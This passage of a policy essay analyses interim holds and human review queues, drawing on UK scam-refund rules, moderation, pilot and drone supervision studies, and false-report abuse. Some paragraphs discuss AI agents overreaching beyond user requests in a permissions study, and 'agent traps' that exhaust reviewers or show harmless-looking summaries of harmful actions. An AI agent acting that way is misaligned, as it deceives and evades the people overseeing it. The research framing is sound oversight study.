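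But the bank pays the £25 an hour for hiring, while the £78 saving goes to its customers. If the bank bears none of the customers' delay costs, it saves money by not hiring. If it had to compensate them for a third of those costs, hiring would save it £26 an hour, slightly more than the £25 it would spend. A similar incentive exists when the flagged action goes ahead during the review. A social network loses little by leaving harmful posts up while they await review, which may be one reason Meta let the cross-check backlog grow.

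The bank may still hire because customers might leave or a regulator might penalise it, as the CFPB did Wells Fargo. However, customers can rarely compare waiting times before choosing a bank, and a penalty usually comes long after the wait.

If this is right, we should expect an operator that starts to bear one of the costs to spend money reducing it, and to give much less attention to costs that still fall on others. Britain has recently run something close to a test of this.

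### What British banks did once they had to refund victims

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a domestic transfer, normally within five business days. The sending and receiving banks evenly split each refund, which is capped at £85,000 per claim. The sending bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a customer who was too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

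Before that, refunds followed a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed it refunded 68% of the money their customers lost. Other firms, excluding one bank with its own guarantee, refunded 17%. Receiving banks generally paid nothing.

The £73 million-a-year fall in losses mentioned earlier, about 21% of the 2023 level, comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group, and in the same month banks gained the power to hold payments for longer.

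The best evidence that the refund rule mattered is that losses fell most where it changed firms' incentives most. The five firms with the highest share of scam money in the transfers they received cut that share by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest shares cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of this would have happened anyway, because firms with an unusually bad year tend to do better the next. But interviews also suggest the rule had an effect. One firm outside the old code said the prospect of refunds had led its chief executive to review its controls. Among other things, it added a system for holding and releasing riskier payments, and its losses were about 50% below forecast.

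UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that the evaluation undercounts scams that take a long time to discover. Victims of romance scams, for example, make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed. Frontier Economics accepts this limitation. It counted only scams that victims reported within six months, which made up 80% of the value of scams in 2023, so the effect on slower scams is still unknown.

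The refund rule makes it expensive to release a scam payment but leaves a mistaken hold almost free. In the earlier example of a £9,000 transfer, a scam cost £5,000 after recoveries, a delay cost an honest customer £40, and the right threshold for a hold was 0.8%. Suppose a mistaken hold costs the bank itself £10 in lost business. A bank that refunded 17% of losses bore £850 of the £5,000, so its own threshold was 10/860, or 1.2%. Now that it bears half the loss, its threshold is 10/2,510, or 0.4%. On these figures, the bank held too few payments before the rule and holds too many now. (The £5,000 is probably too low. It assumes that banks recover 44% of the money, whereas Frontier Economics found that sending firms recovered 16% of the value of claims they had to refund.)

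Frontier Economics couldn't test in its evaluation whether banks now hold too many payments, because firms gave it no comparable data on how often they hold payments, how often they do so wrongly, or how many legitimate payments they delay. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". A second also held more at first, but said it now resolves cases faster and stops fewer genuine payments. A third worried that delays might leave business customers unable to pay their staff. The financial ombudsman reported relatively few complaints about delays, but customers may not bother to complain about a payment that arrives two days late.

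The missing data are consistent with the argument about incentives, because banks pay for scams but not for most of the harm a delay causes. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules formal consultation on the refund policy for December 2026, which would be a good time to ask for the missing data.

### Compensation and staffing duties

At present, a bank owes the customer only interest and charges for a delay. Wider compensation would make mistaken holds more expensive for the bank. To reach the right threshold, the bank should bear the same share of the cost of a delay as it does of the loss from a scam. If it pays half the loss from a scam, it should bear £20 of the £40 cost of a delay, so it would owe the customer £10 on top of the £10 it loses in business. If it owed her the full £40, its threshold would rise to 2% and it would release too many scams. The shares also have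 to be large, because a bank that bore 1% of each cost would have the right threshold but almost no reason to hire investigators.

Compensation might also lead some customers to order odd-looking payments so they can collect it. The refund rule raised a similar worry, that customers who expected their money back would take less care, but Frontier Economics found no evidence of this. Banks cited carelessness in rejecting only about 3% of claims, although they said the test for it was hard to apply. In a January 2025 survey, 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so most had no reason to change their behaviour.

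A regulator could instead require banks to decide held payments within a set time, no matter whom the delay hurts. This works even if customers never complain, but it can make reviewers rush, as deadlines seem to have done at the FDA, and it is harder on small firms. If a bank's only reviewer can decide ten cases an hour and eight arrive, a decision takes 30 minutes on average. In a team of ten reviewers with 80 arrivals an hour, each reviewer is just as busy, but a decision takes only about seven minutes because a free colleague can pick up the next case. To match that, the small bank would have to pay reviewers for a lot of idle time.

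### Approving an action or vetoing it

Hiring more reviewers helps only if they review properly, and the interim rule also affects whether they do. Sheridan and Verplank's scale distinguished systems that act only on approval from systems that act unless vetoed. Researchers also call these arrangements *management by consent* and *management by exception*. People often consent without noticing what they have agreed to, which makes management by consent less safe than it sounds.

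In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instructions had incompatible goals or the automation carried them out wrongly. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss the automation's mistakes when it did more than they expected. The manager of the online shop would make the same kind of mistake if she approved the refunds without noticing that the program also closed the buyers' accounts.

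Olson and Sarter's experiment had no veto condition, so it can't show which arrangement is better. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) included one in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Twelve people each supervised four simulated armed drones in two half-hour sessions, one much busier than the other. Three used a system that gave up to 30 seconds' warning, then armed and fired the weapons by itself unless they vetoed the action. The other nine gave every command themselves, with help from a table of times, a visual timeline, or a timeline with recommendations for spreading out the work.

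In the busy session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the group with recommendations, but not significantly higher than the other two. Its drones also spent less time waiting for the operator. There were only eight strikes on the wrong targets in the whole experiment, and the differences between the groups were not significant. This is weak evidence for the warning in the report's summary that the veto system led to more such strikes. Each group had only three people, so one careless operator could have produced the pattern.

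In the experiment, the drones waited mostly because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. This accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the calm session and 72% in the busy one. Waiting while the operator dealt with another drone accounted for only 5% and 11%, respectively. A queue calculation can therefore leave out most of the delay if reviewers have to spot the cases themselves.

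Mitchell and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ruff and colleagues, in which drone operators did better with consent than with either a veto or manual control. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Mitchell and colleagues never tested consent alone. The closest version they tested added the recommendations, and operators spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they neglected the drones.

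A person with a veto also has to decide when to use it. Dekker and Woods studied this problem with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. A controller who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for more leaves little time to fix it.

How much more protection consent gives than a veto depends on whether people who don't read requests approve them or leave them unanswered. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful requests. The user reads and refuses 30, approves 50 without reading them, and never answers the other 20. Consent blocks both the refused and the unanswered requests, 50 in all, while a veto blocks only the 30 he refused. But consent also blocks harmless requests that nobody answers. If a veto spared the user so much routine clicking that he read and refused 50 of the harmful requests, the two would be equally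 safe.

No recent experiment with AI agents seems to have directly tested how the interim rule changes people's behaviour. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised an agent on eight tasks by watching a playback of its actions, and they approved the actions by letting the playback continue. But the researchers compared them with people working alone, not with people who had to approve each step. The design also gives no way to tell a participant who agrees from one who has stopped watching.

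*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people will read requests more carefully if they see fewer of them. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second relied on a model to review them. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

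The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for the group that saw every request, but it blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, they had personally approved 133. The lower number of requests may not explain the difference in blocking, since the designs differed in other ways and setting a rule may have made people feel protected. More than a third of the actions in the study were overreach, far more than most users would see in practice, which probably kept everyone unusually alert.

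### When the reviewer starts from the interim state

Moderators have to judge whether a post breaks the rules, but one who is unsure, or afraid of blame, may prefer to leave the post hidden or visible, as they found it. The interim state can therefore affect the final decision even when the review happens on time.

The evidence for this is indirect. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation testbed for psychologists who make diagnoses with help from AI, varied how hard it was to reject the software's recommendation. One extra confirmation click raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points. This is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real clinic, but a moderator who has to fill in a form to restore a post must do much more than click once.

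An accuracy score combines how well people tell cases apart with how readily they say yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates the two. Software recommendations made people readier to say yes but no better at telling cases apart. People who knew more about the task were better at telling cases apart, but their knowledge had no effect on how readily they said yes. If the same is true of moderators, hiring more experienced ones won't remove the bias toward saying yes.

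Both studies tested recommendations, whereas an interim state results from an action the system has already taken. A social network could test whether that state affects moderators' decisions by hiding 1,000 randomly chosen flagged posts until review and leaving another 1,000 up. If moderators found violations in 70% of the hidden posts and 60% of the visible ones, the interim state would almost certainly be responsible, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. The network could reduce the harm by limiting the test to spam and other minor cases.

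The bias would also distort the overturn rate. If 60% of flags are right but moderators uphold 70% of them when the posts are hidden, the flags look more accurate than they are, and the network may conclude that it should hide even more posts.

The simplest remedy is to hide the interim state from the reviewer, but this can also hide the reason for the flag, which often helps. If software flagged one scene in a 40-minute video, a moderator who doesn't know which scene has to watch the whole thing. The network could show her the scene but not whether the video is up, and have the system carry out her decision so that restoring a post takes no more effort than removing it. It is harder to hide the state from a fraud investigator, who can't phone a customer about a held payment without knowing that it is on hold.

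### False flags as a weapon

If a report is enough to hide a post or stop a sale, people can use reports to hurt each other. Suppose a marketplace hides reported listings until a reviewer checks them, which takes three days, and a toy seller falsely reports a rival's product as unsafe just before Christmas. If the toy seller gains £500 in sales from the rival during those three days, the report pays off even if the reviewer then makes the right decision. Because the gain comes from the delay, faster review would deter the seller but more accurate review wouldn't.

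Copyright notices show how many doubtful reports such a rule can attract. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's web search. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material clearly didn't match the work the sender wanted to protect, and 28.4% had features that raised questions about their validity. Many of these requests were probably mistakes rather than attacks, because large rights holders send notices automatically, but a wrongful removal harms the page's owner either way.

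Mass reporting is more clearly deliberate. In December 2021 Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members sent hundreds or thousands of complaints against critics of the government. Some posed as their targets and reported the real accounts as fake. A platform that hides a post after 50 complaints therefore lets anyone who controls 50 accounts get a post hidden. Even 1,000 coordinated complaints about one post may contain no more information than a single complaint.

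Penalties are of limited help against false reports. If the marketplace can prove bad faith in only one false report out of 20, the penalty has to exceed £10,000 to outweigh a gain of £500. A parent deciding whether to report a dangerous toy, with a 1% risk of a wrongful penalty, would then face an expected cost of £100 and would probably keep quiet. American copyright law avoids this by making senders of takedown notices liable only if they knowingly misrepresent the facts, though this also protects careless senders. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones, but this does little to stop someone who can open a new account.

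It is usually better to reduce what a false report can achieve. The marketplace could hide a listing only if other evidence supports the report, such as a match with a list of recalled products, and otherwise leave it up during a fast review. It could also give more weight to people whose past reports were right. Both measures delay action on some true reports. A woman who finds an intimate image of herself online has probably never reported anything before, so reports of that kind should take effect at once, whoever sends them.

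### How wrongdoers gain from delay

If a flag has no effect until a human reviews the case, wrongdoers benefit from every hour their case waits. Suppose a fraudster sells fake concert tickets and makes £200 an hour until a reviewer removes the listing. He makes £400 during a two-hour wait. If reviewers decide 100 cases an hour, he can add ten hours to the queue by posting 1,000 harmless listings that look suspicious. At a penny each, these listings cost him £10 and earn him another £2,000.

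People who supervise AI agents may face similar attacks. Google DeepMind's work on "agent traps", cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describes possible future attacks that cause approval fatigue in reviewers or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

The marketplace could group near-identical listings into one case and limit how many flagged listings a new seller can have at once. The limit would also catch some honest businesses, such as a bookshop that uploads its whole stock on its first day. A restricted state, in which flagged sales go ahead but the marketplace holds the money until the review, might burden everyone less. Fraudsters would then gain nothing from a longer queue, although honest sellers would be paid late and some buyers might still miss the concert.

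Wrongdoers can also adapt to the rule. If a bank checks only transfers above £1,000, a fraudster can ask the victim for several payments of £950. Frontier Economics found some evidence that scams involved more transactions after the refund rule began, and some banks said they had moved away from simple value thresholds. Scam payments to accounts abroad, which the refund rule doesn't cover, also rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

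The policy's net benefit depends on how much of the rise in scams abroad the refund rule caused, which is unclear. Frontier Economics estimated a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year, after subtracting firms' extra costs from the fall in scams. If the rule caused the entire rise abroad, and scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the result ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million. Scams at home might have increased without the rule, so the true benefit could be larger.

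Keeping thresholds secret makes them harder to avoid, but it also makes mistaken holds harder to challenge. Meta used the same argument to keep its cross-check lists secret. A bank can reduce this conflict by publishing how long a hold can last and how to end it, while keeping the warning signs secret. Fraudsters will still learn some of the signs by trial and error. Random holds would be harder to predict, but British banks can't use the extra delay for them because they need reasonable grounds to suspect each payment.
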